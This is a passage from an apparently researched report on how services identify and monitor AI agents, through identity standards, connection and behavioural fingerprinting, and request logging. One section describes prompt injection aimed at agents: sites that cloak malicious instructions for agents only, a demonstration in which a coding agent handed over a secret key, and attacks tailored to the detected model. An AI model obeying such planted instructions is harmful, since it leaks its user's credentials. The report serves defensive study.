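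A missing identifier can also be evidence that an agent is harmful, but only if most honest agents have one. Suppose 10,000 agents contact an API, 100 of them are harmful, and none of the harmful ones has an identifier. The table shows how the strength of this evidence changes as more of the 9,900 honest agents adopt identifiers.

| Honest agents with an identifier | Honest agents without one | Harmful agents without one | Share of unidentified agents that are harmful |
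|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,405 | 100 | 1% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 100 | 2% |
| 90% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect identifiers to be useful once a plurality of agents carry them. This is plausible for logging and tracing, which work for any agent that has an identifier. But as the table shows, a missing identifier is weak evidence of harm until nearly all agents have one, and it is even weaker on a public website, where human visitors don't have one either.

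A broken credential, such as an invalid token or a gap in the delegation chain, is more suspicious than a missing one. So are repeated attempts to register again after a refusal. Misconfigured software can also cause some of these signs, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest using them to decide which traffic deserves closer scrutiny, more detailed logging or tighter rate limits. They also suggest watching the ratio of identified to unidentified traffic, since a sudden change could indicate an automated attack.

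The case for these uses is based mainly on reasoning about what the data would allow. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give no measurements of how many more attacks a service would detect with identifiers.

### OIDC-A, MCP-Identity and Microsoft Entra Agent ID

OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A), the scheme in the hospital example, extends OpenID Connect, a protocol that many consumer and business login systems already use. An identity provider uses the protocol to confirm to another service who a user is. OIDC-A does the same for agents and adds their metadata and delegation chains. The receiving service can verify that the provider issued the token and that nobody has altered it. In the example, the insurer also relies on a trusted registry, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues do not specify who runs it.

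Microsoft Entra Agent ID works mainly within one organisation. Microsoft both supplies the identity system and runs the registry. Its platform issues credentials, authenticates agents, controls their access, and monitors and revokes them. Administrators can see warnings about failed access attempts, sudden increases in sign-ins and use of unfamiliar resources, and can mark an agent as "confirmed compromised". The organisation can therefore monitor its own agents well, but an outside service has much less basis for trusting or interpreting the same credentials.

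MCP-Identity is a specification for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect language models to tools and data. MCP already authorises agents through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access with tokens. Mittelsteadt and colleagues name MCP-Identity as a competitor to OIDC-A but do not describe its checks or say who would run its registry.

None of the three has become the common standard. Mittelsteadt and colleagues count dozens of incompatible frameworks with no clear leader, but don't say how many agents use each one. Microsoft's product is in operation, though the company still labels its feature for detecting risky agents a preview. Without a common format, a bank or hospital would have to support several schemes or ignore some of the identifiers it receives.

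Mittelsteadt and colleagues judge that current proposals verify who issued or operates an agent better than they verify who is accountable for it, what it may do, or whether it belongs to a delegation chain.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is working on how to apply existing identity standards to agents, but has not yet published a full practical guide. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The first effort would cover agents inside organisations but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not address the problem faced by public websites, which have no control over the agents that visit them.

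The proposal drew more than 600 responses, and the NCCoE has since added consumer uses to the project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Consumer uses are harder, according to NIST's August post, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if the customer has shared a password. The standards body FIDO is looking at credentials that would bind an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

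On 27 October, Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep a record that the agent cannot alter. It should also keep an agent's permissions separate from the agent's decisions, so that a malicious prompt cannot widen its access.

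NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems and lessons from building them. In November, the NCCoE was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

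### Missing, discarded and stolen identifiers

An attacker who runs a model on private machines has no reason to register an agent honestly. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that most such agents will carry no identifier, and expect identifiers to appear first on agents that model providers host or businesses deploy. They argue that recognising identified agents would still reduce the unexplained traffic defenders have to investigate. They also note that attackers hijack legitimate agents. In the s1ngularity attack of 2025, for example, attackers used malicious prompts to make their victims' own agents help steal credentials. An identifier would help in such a case only if the agent presented it to a service that could check it.

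Agents that use ordinary web browsers are another large gap. A program that calls an API can attach a token to every request, but a browser session has no standard place for an agent to state its identity and permissions. A browser could send signed requests under Web Bot Auth, but the signature would normally identify only the operator. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore expect identifiers to work best on APIs and worst against agents that deliberately use a browser, which leaves the service to rely on other evidence.

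An attacker can also register an agent, use it briefly and replace it with another. Each new identifier has no history, so the service cannot connect it with the last one or build a useful baseline. A registry can make this harder by checking who applies and looking for repeated registrations. Services can also give new identifiers less access until they have a record of normal use, but honest newcomers face the same restrictions, as they might under Web Bot Auth.

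Stolen tokens are a problem because many work for anyone who presents them. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that only the intended service will accept. It also points to DPoP, which makes a copied token useless without the sender's private key. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Restricted tokens and DPoP reduce the risk from a leaked token but offer little protection if an attacker takes over the agent itself, since the agent can still use its own key.

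### Checking what the agent is running

A genuine identifier can come with false metadata. For instance, a token might name OpenModel-7B while the agent uses a different model. Remote attestation could help expose this mismatch. In a typical design, secure hardware in a server computes a hash of the software the server has loaded and signs the result. A remote service can then compare that hash with the one it expects.

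Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider attestation by a provider technically feasible in a controlled cloud environment, but it is not yet widespread or standardised. Checking an agent as it works is much harder. A service can verify a fixed program once, when it starts, but an agent's behaviour changes as it reads new material, calls tools and starts other agents. The claims agent could have passed a check of its code and model both before and after the hijacking, because the malicious prompt changed neither.

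Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore recommend introducing verification in stages. Early standards would cover the issuer, the operator and whether the credential is still valid. Later ones would add stronger evidence about permissions, delegation and behaviour. Until those later standards exist, a service will often have better evidence of who vouches for an agent than of what the agent is doing.

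### Privacy and commercial secrets

The hospital's token shows the insurer which employee authorised the agent, which model it uses and what the hospital has delegated to it. Sending such details to every service an agent visits could reveal how a product works or which companies its maker deals with. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that organisations may therefore disclose less or not adopt identifiers at all.

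Detailed records can also conflict with privacy law. Investigators benefit when organisations keep them for a long time, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need. A lasting identifier for someone's personal shopping assistant could also be used to track that person, which is why the Web Bot Auth draft discourages keys tied to individuals.

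Cryptography can partly address the privacy risks of identifying agents. With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent could show that it has permission to make financial transactions without revealing who granted it. Organisations could also report incidents under pseudonyms, so that a central body could see that several reports involved the same agent without learning who filed them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe these techniques as available but complex and not yet widely deployed. They recommend funding further work on the techniques and limiting how long and for what purposes organisations keep the data.

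Hiding information also makes it less useful for detection. If the claims agent had concealed its authorising organisation, the insurer could still have blocked it but would not have known to call the hospital. A registry could hold that information and release it only after an incident. This would protect privacy in normal use, but would make the registry a more attractive target for attackers and require everyone to trust its operator.

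### The case for starting with critical infrastructure

Identifiers are useful only if agent providers issue them and services read them, so neither group has much reason to start first. Providers also have to do much of the work, while the main security benefits go to the services. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose breaking this deadlock by having critical infrastructure operators, starting with those in healthcare and finance, require an identifier from every external agent that uses their systems.

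They argue that these sectors are likely to use agents early, for tasks such as insurance claims and payments, and are large enough to influence the companies that supply agents. Attacks on these sectors can also do severe harm. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that more than half of ransomware attacks in 2025 targeted critical infrastructure. They also cite *Hacked to Pieces?*, by Neprash and colleagues, which found that ransomware attacks on hospitals were associated with a 34–38% increase in deaths among inpatients.

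Regulators could extend existing identification rules to cover agents and the people responsible for them. American health IT systems must already assign each user a unique name or number, and banks must verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also suggest grants or tax credits to help operators pay for new logging, access controls and software that reads identifiers. Governments would have to decide whether to trust commercial registries or set up a registry for each sector.

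The ransomware figures show how much harm attacks can do, but not that identifiers would prevent it. A criminal group breaking into a hospital's network would have no reason to register its agent or go through the claims API. The practical argument is stronger, because hospitals, insurers and banks often exchange data through APIs with partners they already know, so they can require identifiers without turning away the public. On such an API, adoption could come close to the 99% in the table, and an agent without an identifier would stand out.

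## Recognising undeclared agents from connections, headers and behaviour

Unlike an insurer's API, a public website cannot turn away every agent that arrives without an identifier, and some agents look much like its human visitors. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Staufer and colleagues that 6 of 30 agents presented themselves as ordinary browsers.

A site can try to recognise an undeclared agent by its fingerprint. It first collects sessions whose source it knows, for example by running the agents itself, and lists each session's traits, such as the encryption methods the client offers or the average gap between key presses. It then uses these sessions to train a classifier, a program that learns which combinations of traits go with which client. When an unknown client connects, the classifier picks the most likely match.

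Four studies from 2026 tested how well this works. Kang and colleagues built a site with seven pages, each requiring one small action, such as submitting an email address or clicking a button that appears only under the mouse pointer. They sent six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern) through it 30 times each. For comparison, they recorded 30 people and 30 sessions from each of three conventional crawlers.

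Fayolle and colleagues fingerprinted the clients they had used to test website defences, drawing on 1,383 usable visits. They looked only at technical traits, not behaviour. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded both. They had seven agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test site, with 1,000 runs per agent, and collected 546 sessions from 56 students doing the same tasks.

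*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a site operator who already knows that a visitor is an agent can identify the language model driving it. Each of 14 models attempted 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, while a script in the page recorded what the agent did and when.

Most of the results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the sessions attributed to a client that really came from it, and recall is the share of that client's sessions that the classifier finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and runs from 0 to 1. If Skyvern produces 160 sessions and the classifier attributes 100 to it, 80 of them correctly, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.62. The studies usually report an average over all the clients.

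### The TLS handshake

Apart from the IP address, the Client Hello is the earliest evidence a site receives. It lists the TLS versions, cipher suites (encryption methods) and extensions (optional protocol features) that the client supports. JA3, a widely used fingerprint, combines the version, cipher suites, extensions and some further cryptographic settings, in the order the client sent them, into a single hash. Clients built on the same software tend to produce the same hash, so a site can look up a client's hash in a table of known values.

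JA3 became less useful when Chrome began shuffling the order of its TLS extensions, because the same browser then produced a different hash on each connection. JA4, its successor, sorts the extensions before hashing them. The first part of a JA4 fingerprint is also readable. Most connections in the study by Kang and colleagues had a fingerprint beginning `t13d1516h2`, which stands for a TCP connection using TLS 1.3 to a named site, with 15 cipher suites, 16 extensions and a preference for HTTP/2. They shared this prefix because the agents ran in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome and Edge are based.

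A handshake therefore identifies the software that opened the connection, which may not be specific to the agent. Fayolle and colleagues identified ChatGPT Agent every time, because it ran in the cloud on an unusual set-up that offered 28 cipher suites and only 12 extensions. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw used the copy of Chrome installed on the researchers' machines and produced the same JA4 values as a person using that browser. With JA4 alone, the classifier identified the right client in only 45% of visits.

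One client can also have several fingerprints. The JA4 value changes when a browser connects over QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, or resumes an earlier TLS session.

Some of the traits that distinguish agents come from the machines they run on. Kang and colleagues found that Browser Use and Skyvern listed the AES cipher first, while the other four agents listed ChaCha20 first. Chromium chooses the order based on whether the computer has hardware that speeds up AES. If Skyvern's operator moved it to a different type of server, the order could change even though the agent stayed the same.

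### HTTP/2 settings

Once the encrypted connection is open, most modern clients use HTTP/2, which carries many requests over one connection. The client starts by sending its settings, such as how much data it will accept at once. It may also give some requests priority over others, and it lists the basic parts of each request in a characteristic order. Researchers at Akamai showed that these choices together can identify the client's software. The client sends them encrypted, so only the receiving service or its reverse proxy can use them.

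The six agents that Kang and colleagues tested had almost the same HTTP/2 settings, again because of Chromium, with two useful exceptions. Browser Use gave one early request a priority of 220, where every other agent gave it 256. About 13% of Skyvern's connections listed the parts of the request in an order that no other agent used, which suggests that a second program was sending some of its requests. The three crawlers never used HTTP/2.

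With the TLS and HTTP/2 traits together, the classifier had an average F1 of 0.74. It scored 0.98 on both Browser Use and Skyvern but zero on Gemini, because Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT had nearly identical connections. The priority value may not stay useful for long, since recent versions of Chrome have mostly stopped sending it.

### Headers and browser traits that contradict one another

A browser describes itself and its requests in several headers. User-Agent gives the browser's name and version, and Chromium-based browsers repeat much of this in a newer header, Sec-CH-UA. The Sec-Fetch headers describe how each request came about, for instance whether the user opened a page or the page loaded an image. In an ordinary browser the same software fills in all of these headers, so they agree. An automation tool may change one and leave the others unchanged, which can make them inconsistent.

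In 93% of AutoGen's requests, the Sec-CH-UA header named the browser as HeadlessChrome (Chrome running without a window), while the User-Agent header usually named Microsoft Edge. Browser Use's headers named the browser consistently, but Kang and colleagues judged the Sec-Fetch headers impossible in 89% of its requests. Under one of their rules, a request for an image embedded in a page should never carry the value that means "no originating page", because such a request always originates from the page.

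Another of their rules is probably too strict for general use. It flags any request to open a page if the request lacks the marker for a user's click, but a normal browser also omits the marker when a script opens the page.

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had no such contradictions, but they were still easy to recognise as automated because their headers named HeadlessChrome and left out the user's preferred language. Skyvern's headers were the closest to a person's.

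A script in the page can check many more traits, including the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Both Wang and colleagues and Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels. It sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut, instead of Cmd+V. Skyvern reported New York time when running on a Mac set to Los Angeles time.

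Fayolle and colleagues also tested some agents' "stealth" modes, which are designed to hide signs of automation, and found that they often made the agents easier to detect. In stealth mode, Crawl4AI reported a permission setting that does not exist in the browser standard and indicated that it had arrived from websites it had not visited. Crawl4AI and Browser Use also did worse against reCAPTCHA v3 with stealth mode on.

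Checking for contradictions, unlike matching against known fingerprints, can work on a client the site has never encountered. But a contradiction shows only that something has altered the browser's usual output. An AI agent, a conventional bot or a person with a privacy extension might produce one.

### Pauses while the model decides

An agent usually has to wait for its model before it acts, so its requests tend to arrive in bursts with pauses between them. The length and regularity of these pauses depend on the model, how often the agent's software calls it, and how busy the model provider's servers are.

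In the tests by Kang and colleagues, Claude worked quickly and at much the same pace each time, while Gemini was slow but regular. ChatGPT acted in short bursts separated by long pauses, and 7 of its 30 runs took around 700 seconds, far longer than the rest. AutoGen left the longest gaps between actions, probably because it calls the model for each one.

Request timing alone identified the client in 86% of complete sessions. It was much worse at recognising people, with an F1 of 0.54, the lowest for any type of client. People also pause to read and think, so a ten-second gap could come from a model or a person. Timing is also of little use early in a visit, since a site needs many requests to measure a pattern. After the first few requests, the average F1 was only about 0.3.

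### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

The strongest evidence in these studies came from what clients did on the page. A script records each key press, click, scroll and mouse movement, and when it happened, then sends the record to the site.

Wang and colleagues found large differences in how agents and people enter text. ChatGPT Agent and two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, pasted text into forms. Claude for Chrome normally filled in a whole field at once without pressing any keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus did press keys, but with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds. A person typing 60 words a minute leaves gaps of about 200 milliseconds. People's timing also varied far more, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

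Some of these habits come directly from the agent's code. When Skyvern enters a long text, it inserts all but the last 20 characters at once, then types the remaining characters 10 milliseconds apart. The researchers saw this in their recordings and confirmed it in Skyvern's published source code.

Scrolling depends partly on how the agent reads a page. An agent that reads the page's underlying code can locate a button and jump straight to it, while one that works from screenshots has to scroll a little, take another screenshot, and continue. All seven agents moved the page in jumps, whereas people scroll smoothly.

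Behaviour also separated Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, whose connections were almost identical. Kang and colleagues found that the three agents differed consistently in how far they moved the mouse and how many keys they pressed. Using only behavioural traits, their classifier made no mistakes in labelling agents and people.

However, the two studies report different typing behaviour for particular agents. Claude filled in fields without key presses in one study and typed every character in the other, probably because Wang and colleagues tested Anthropic's browser extension, while Kang and colleagues used its tool for controlling a whole computer. A site that can recognise Claude in one of these products might not recognise it in the other.

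Behavioural evidence also requires a web page. A client that calls an API loads no page and runs no script, so the service can use only the connection, the headers and the timing. The service has the same limited evidence about simple crawlers, although on a site where nearly every visitor runs the script, failing to run it is a sign of automation.

### What the near-perfect scores mean

The table shows the average F1 for each type of evidence. The studies used different clients and traits, so small differences between columns mean little.

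| Evidence | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | Not tested | 0.54 | Not tested |
| TLS | 0.74 (with HTTP/2) | 0.42 | Not tested |
| HTTP headers | 0.79 | Included in browser traits | Not tested |
| Request timing | 0.85 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Browser traits | Not tested | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour on the page | 1.00 (agents and people only) | Not tested | 1.00 |
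| Everything the study collected | 1.00 (agents and people only) | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In each study, the classifier chose from a fixed list of clients it had already learned, so a perfect score here means that it sorted sessions correctly among those clients. On the open web, it would still give an agent outside the list one of the existing labels, unless it could label a session as unknown.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested that ability by leaving out one model at a time and checking whether the classifier scored its sessions as less familiar than the rest. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random session from the left-out model looks less familiar than one from a known model. Guessing would give 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when the classifier knew it, scored below 0.5 on three of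 the four sets, meaning its sessions usually looked more familiar than those from known models.

Kang and colleagues also recorded only 30 human sessions. They misclassified none, but the actual false positive rate could still be almost 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would be far too high for a shop that blocked visitors on this basis. All 30 people used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers, so the high scores for recognising people from their connections and headers may partly reflect that one computer. When the researchers removed traits that could reveal the source of the traffic, the F1 score for recognising people from TLS and HTTP/2 fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Wang and colleagues recorded more sessions, from people using their own computers, but the participants were all students at one university.

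The test sites made the task easier too. Kang and colleagues told agents and people to visit the same pages in the same order and do one thing on each. Four of the six agents skipped the last scenario in all 30 runs, and the classifier could use which pages a client had visited. Page visits are a reliable clue on a site with seven set pages, but a real shop has no equivalent because its customers can go wherever they like.

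Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with Cloudflare's bot detection. Their classifier recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare's system detected only one. This is good evidence that agents in real browsers get past a widely used product, which fits the earlier results for Turnstile. It is weaker evidence that the new classifier would do better in practice, because it had been trained on those seven agents on the same site, while Cloudflare's system has to work on millions of sites without blocking their customers.

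A site would often need to recognise an agent before the session ends. After three requests, the classifier that Kang and colleagues built had an average F1 of just over 0.6, relying mostly on headers and the TLS handshake. This score measures whether the classifier named the right client, so mistaking Claude for Gemini counts as a full error even though both are agents. Automatic blocking would require a higher score than this for separating agents from people. That task is probably easier, but the researchers do not report a score for it after three requests.

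A correct match, like a valid signature, does not indicate intent. It is useful mainly for deciding which rules to apply, linking sessions that share an unusual fingerprint, and detecting clients that misidentify themselves.

### When agents, models and pages change

Only Lugoloobi and colleagues measured in detail how well a classifier works when conditions change after training. Their best-known figure, an F1 of 0.96, is for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks. The averages are lower, and they fall steeply when the classifier is used on a new task, site or agent framework (the software that shows the page to the model and carries out its actions).

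| What the classifier trained on | What it then faced | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One set of tasks | New sessions from the same set | 0.73–0.79 |
| One set of tasks | Another set on the same site | 0.41–0.56 |
| Both sets on one site | New sessions from either set | 0.71–0.81 |
| Wikipedia or Amazon | The other site | 0.26–0.30 |
| One agent framework (six models) | Another framework | 0.10–0.21 |
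| Both frameworks (six models) | New sessions from either framework | 0.74–0.81 |

Guessing would score about 0.07 with 14 models and 0.17 with six. So when the framework changed, the classifier did no better than chance on average. The model clearly affects the agent's behaviour, but the framework determines which actions are available and how the agent performs them, and the classifier had learned the combination of model and framework.

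The researchers also deliberately changed the agents' behaviour. Adding random delays between actions reduced the scores sharply, because timing had been the most useful evidence. In a test with four models, instructing them all to follow the same browsing procedure cut the F1 from 0.92 to 0.44. In both cases, the scores largely or fully recovered when the classifier was retrained on the changed behaviour. The classifier retrained on delayed sessions relied more on where the agent clicked and which keys it used.

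Retraining took about three seconds of computing, but gathering the labelled sessions for the whole dataset took around three days and cost $2,890 in model fees. A site can gather such sessions for a commercial agent that anyone can run, but not for an agent that an attacker has built privately, because it cannot collect sessions that it knows came from that agent.

The other studies did not test their classifiers on later versions of the agents. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect accuracy to fall as agents develop. Fayolle and colleagues trained and tested on visits from the same four weeks, although they noticed several tools changing during the wider study. Wang and colleagues split a single collection of sessions into training and test sets, and warn that future agents may behave more like people. They also found that a user's instructions can change an agent's fingerprint.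 When they told the agents to type instead of pasting, Claude for Chrome switched from filling in fields to pressing keys.

### Why fingerprints lose their value

Different programs often share a fingerprint because developers build on the same few browsers and libraries. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced the same browser fingerprint when run on a Mac. The classifier labelled it as Atlas every time, because Atlas had produced it most often in the training data. A site that blocked this fingerprint would block all three agents, and possibly some people with the same model of computer.

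Software updates change fingerprints even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Fayolle and colleagues found that two versions of Firefox had different JA4 values because the newer one supported one more or one fewer extension. Browsers update every few weeks, so a site has to keep updating its table of known values. If the table is out of date, the site may treat people with the newest browser as unknown clients, or fail to recognise an agent it identified the week before.

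Some clients deliberately imitate browsers, and software that reproduces another program's Client Hello has existed for years. Cloud agents can also connect through home internet connections instead of data-centre addresses. Fayolle and colleagues traced visits from Skyvern and from the cloud version of Browser Use to more than 30 networks each, and hardly any of the addresses were flagged as belonging to a hosting company.

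Kang and colleagues argue that browsers are hard to imitate well, because a client that copies a browser in one respect usually differs in another. They rank the TLS handshake as the hardest layer to fake and say human behaviour is also hard to fake, but these are estimates that they left for future work to test. The ranking also applies only if the agent is not already running in a real browser. An agent in its owner's copy of Chrome has a genuine Chrome handshake, genuine headers and a home IP address, so it can be recognised mainly by its behaviour, which developers can change in an update.

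Many commercial agents have so far had little reason to behave like people, and the obvious signs in these studies, such as a one-millisecond gap between keystrokes, come from developers doing what was convenient. The results show that agents which make no effort to hide their behaviour are easy to recognise on a page built for the purpose, but not how recognisable an agent would be if its operator had tested it against the same classifier.

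### People who look like agents

Some human users show the same signs that separate agents from typical users. A password manager fills in a field at once, much as Claude for Chrome does. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence without a key press. Someone who cannot use a mouse may move through a page entirely by keyboard. A screen reader can take its user directly to a button or heading, which could look like an agent jumping to an element. Privacy tools that hide or alter browser traits can create the same contradictions as a poorly disguised bot.

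None of the four studies measured how often disabled users would be misclassified. The people recorded in three of the studies were students, people using a laptop the researchers supplied, or the researchers themselves, and Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded no people. The reported error rates are therefore little evidence of how disabled users would fare. These users may also find it hardest to pass the CAPTCHA that a site shows to visitors it suspects. Before a site uses behavioural evidence, it should test it on people who use assistive software. It should also offer visitors a way to get access that does not depend on how they type or move.

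Collecting this evidence also affects every visitor's privacy. Typing and mouse movements are distinctive enough to identify individuals. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people in which the first minute of a browsing session was enough to remove 78–85% of a user's anonymity. A shop that records behaviour to find agents could also use the data to recognise customers who have not logged in.

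For these reasons, using a fingerprint to prompt a closer look is safer than using it to block traffic. A site might limit how quickly a suspected agent can place orders, or ask for confirmation before a payment. It could also seek better evidence from the requests themselves or from planted test prompts.

### Pages that only agents see

A hostile website can use the same signals to attack agents. Showing different content to different visitors is called cloaking, and fraudulent sites have long used it to show harmless pages to search engines and security scanners. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a version aimed at AI agents. The site fingerprints each visitor, shows people a normal page, and gives agents a page with malicious instructions. If those instructions made an agent leak a password, its owner could visit the same address, see only the normal page, and never discover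 the cause.

Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, tried this on an internal site that appeared to hold technical documentation. When a coding agent visited, the site displayed instructions to prove its identity with a secret key stored on the user's machine. The agent complied when running on each of the three models tested, which were from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The demonstration was small and used models that newer ones have since replaced, and it does not show how common such sites are or whether current agents would comply.

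Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that models differ in which malicious instructions they follow, so a site that recognised an agent's model could choose an attack already known to work on it. The site could also serve pages that make an expensive model do a lot of unnecessary reasoning at the user's cost. A security company checking the site with a different model would see only the harmless version. The researchers measured how well a site could identify the model but did not carry out any of these attacks.

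Among other defences, Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with human visitors. This would protect an honest agent from a hostile site, but it would also hide the agent from legitimate sites. Signed requests have the opposite problem, since they identify the agent to attackers as well as to legitimate sites. Other defences avoid this conflict. Agents can treat everything on a page as untrusted, and can keep the part that reads web pages separate from the part that holds passwords and makes decisions. Security scanners can also visit a site under several fingerprints and compare the pages they receive.

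## Finding harmful sequences in API request logs

A shop may identify a visitor as an agent from its fingerprint, but it has to examine what the agent does to learn whether the agent is buying shoes or testing the checkout for a flaw. The main evidence is the request log, where the shop's servers record each request.

A single log entry rarely shows whether an agent's activity is harmful. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from a body that sets standards for testing security software, warns that the steps of an attack involving agents often look benign individually and malicious only when viewed together. The draft covers products that protect agents, but a service judging a visiting agent has the same difficulty.

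### What a log entry has to record

An ordinary web server log gives the client's IP address, the time, the page requested, a status code for the response and the response's size. This is enough to count requests and errors, but it does not show whether a customer read their own order or someone else's. Suppose the shop has an API for orders, and an agent working for customer 7719 asks for an order that belongs to customer 8052. A more useful entry would contain the following:

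| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 October 2026, 12:03:07.412 UTC | Putting requests in order and measuring gaps |
| Account and credential | Customer 7719, token 3f9a | Linking requests from the same client |
| Signer or agent identifier, if any | `assistant.example` | Linking requests across tokens and addresses |
| Action | Read order | Comparing the request with the client's permissions |
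| Object and its owner | Order 48214, customer 8052 | Noticing access to other people's records |
| Outcome and reason | Refused, not the owner | Counting refusals by type |
| Amount returned | 0 records | Noticing bulk copying |
| Session or trace ID | 81c2 | Following one task through several systems |

The owner field matters most when a programmer has forgotten to make the API check who owns an order. The API then returns other customers' orders and logs each request as a success, whereas an API with the check would refuse these requests and log the refusals. Without the owner field, the log shows only a customer reading one order after another with no errors.

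Some companies already log agents' tool calls separately. Qlik, which makes data analysis software, records the tool's name, the client application that called it, the time taken and any error. The entries in MEGA's *Tool Execution* include the parameters the agent supplied and the length of the result. The length would reveal a query that returned a hundred times as much text as usual, even if the query itself looked normal.

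Parameters and results can contain home addresses, medical details or passwords, so a complete log is a target for thieves. A service can reduce this risk by logging each record's number, owner and type instead of its contents, though investigators may later want the missing details.

### Fields for agents in OpenTelemetry and OCSF

An agent's task may leave entries in a model provider's system, a tool server, a database and a security product. VentureBeat reports that much of this data crosses product boundaries. If each product uses its own field names, someone has to translate them before analysis can start. Two open standards now have fields for agents, although both are still changing.

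OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that developers use to record what their software does. It records each operation as a span, which has a start, an end and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for an agent's identifier, the conversation it belongs to, the name of the tool it called, the arguments it passed and the result. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added the details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP.

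Few of these fields are required. For every call to an agent, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the type of operation and the model provider's name. Under these conventions, developers should also add the agent's identifier where it applies and the conversation's identifier where they have it. They must opt in to record the messages, which are likely to contain personal data. The AI fields also don't include the agent's authorised scope or the person who delegated to it, so an analyst would have to get these from another source.

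OpenTelemetry's agent fields mostly describe the operator's side of the exchange, which the receiving service does not normally see. MCP is a partial exception. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, the MCP conventions cover both client and server and pass a shared context between them. A service that offers its tools through MCP could therefore link its log entries to the operator's if both agreed to compare them. OpenTelemetry moved all its AI conventions to a separate repository in 2026, and their status was still "Development" that August.

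The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security logs, so it is closer to what a receiving service needs. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added fields for AI operations. One new object, `message_context`, describes the exchange between an application and an AI system. lmodel's *Class* page lists its contents, which include the AI's role (such as executing a tool), the client application, the service handling the request and a session identifier. The object can appear in events about APIs, databases and running programs. These details come from a development copy of version 1.9.0 and may differ slightly from the released version.

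The object has no field for scope or delegation either. A service can put some of this information in OCSF's general fields. OWASP, a software security non-profit, does this in a sample entry for an agent's tool call. The entry has the agent's name, `agent-123`, in the user field and gives its type as "AI Agent", using OCSF's code for types not on its list.

Microsoft also has a schema that converts agent events from different platforms into one format for Sentinel, its monitoring product. An Internet-Draft, *AI Security Events* (2025), proposes five categories of event for AI agents, including data access and policy enforcement, to supplement OCSF and similar formats. AWS says the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together, which could eventually make it easier to combine operational and security records. For now, a service can store most of the information in the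 table above in a standard format, but must decide for itself how to record ownership, scope and delegation.

### Joining entries into sessions

To find a sequence, the service first has to work out which entries belong together. It typically sorts them by time, groups those that share a cookie, token, account or agent identifier, and ends a session after a period without requests, such as 30 minutes.

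Grouping requests too broadly can hide an attack. Suppose 100 agents share one operator's API key and send equal numbers of requests, and the service normally refuses 2% of each agent's requests. An attacker hijacks one agent, and the service then refuses 20% of that agent's requests. The refusal rate for the whole key rises only to 2.18%, a change that would be easy to miss. If the service could tell the agents apart, it could detect the tenfold increase in the hijacked agent's refusal rate.

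Groups of log entries can also be too narrow. For example, the short-lived tokens that NIST recommends can split one agent's work into many sessions that look unrelated, unless each entry also has a lasting identifier. A service may therefore calculate the same measures for each session, account and operator.

### Patterns that deserve a closer look

Requests outside an agent's declared permissions are the easiest to find, because the service can check each one as it arrives. A single such request is often a mistake, since a model may generate a plausible-sounding API call or rely on outdated documentation. A series of them across unrelated functions looks more like an attempt to find out what the account can access.

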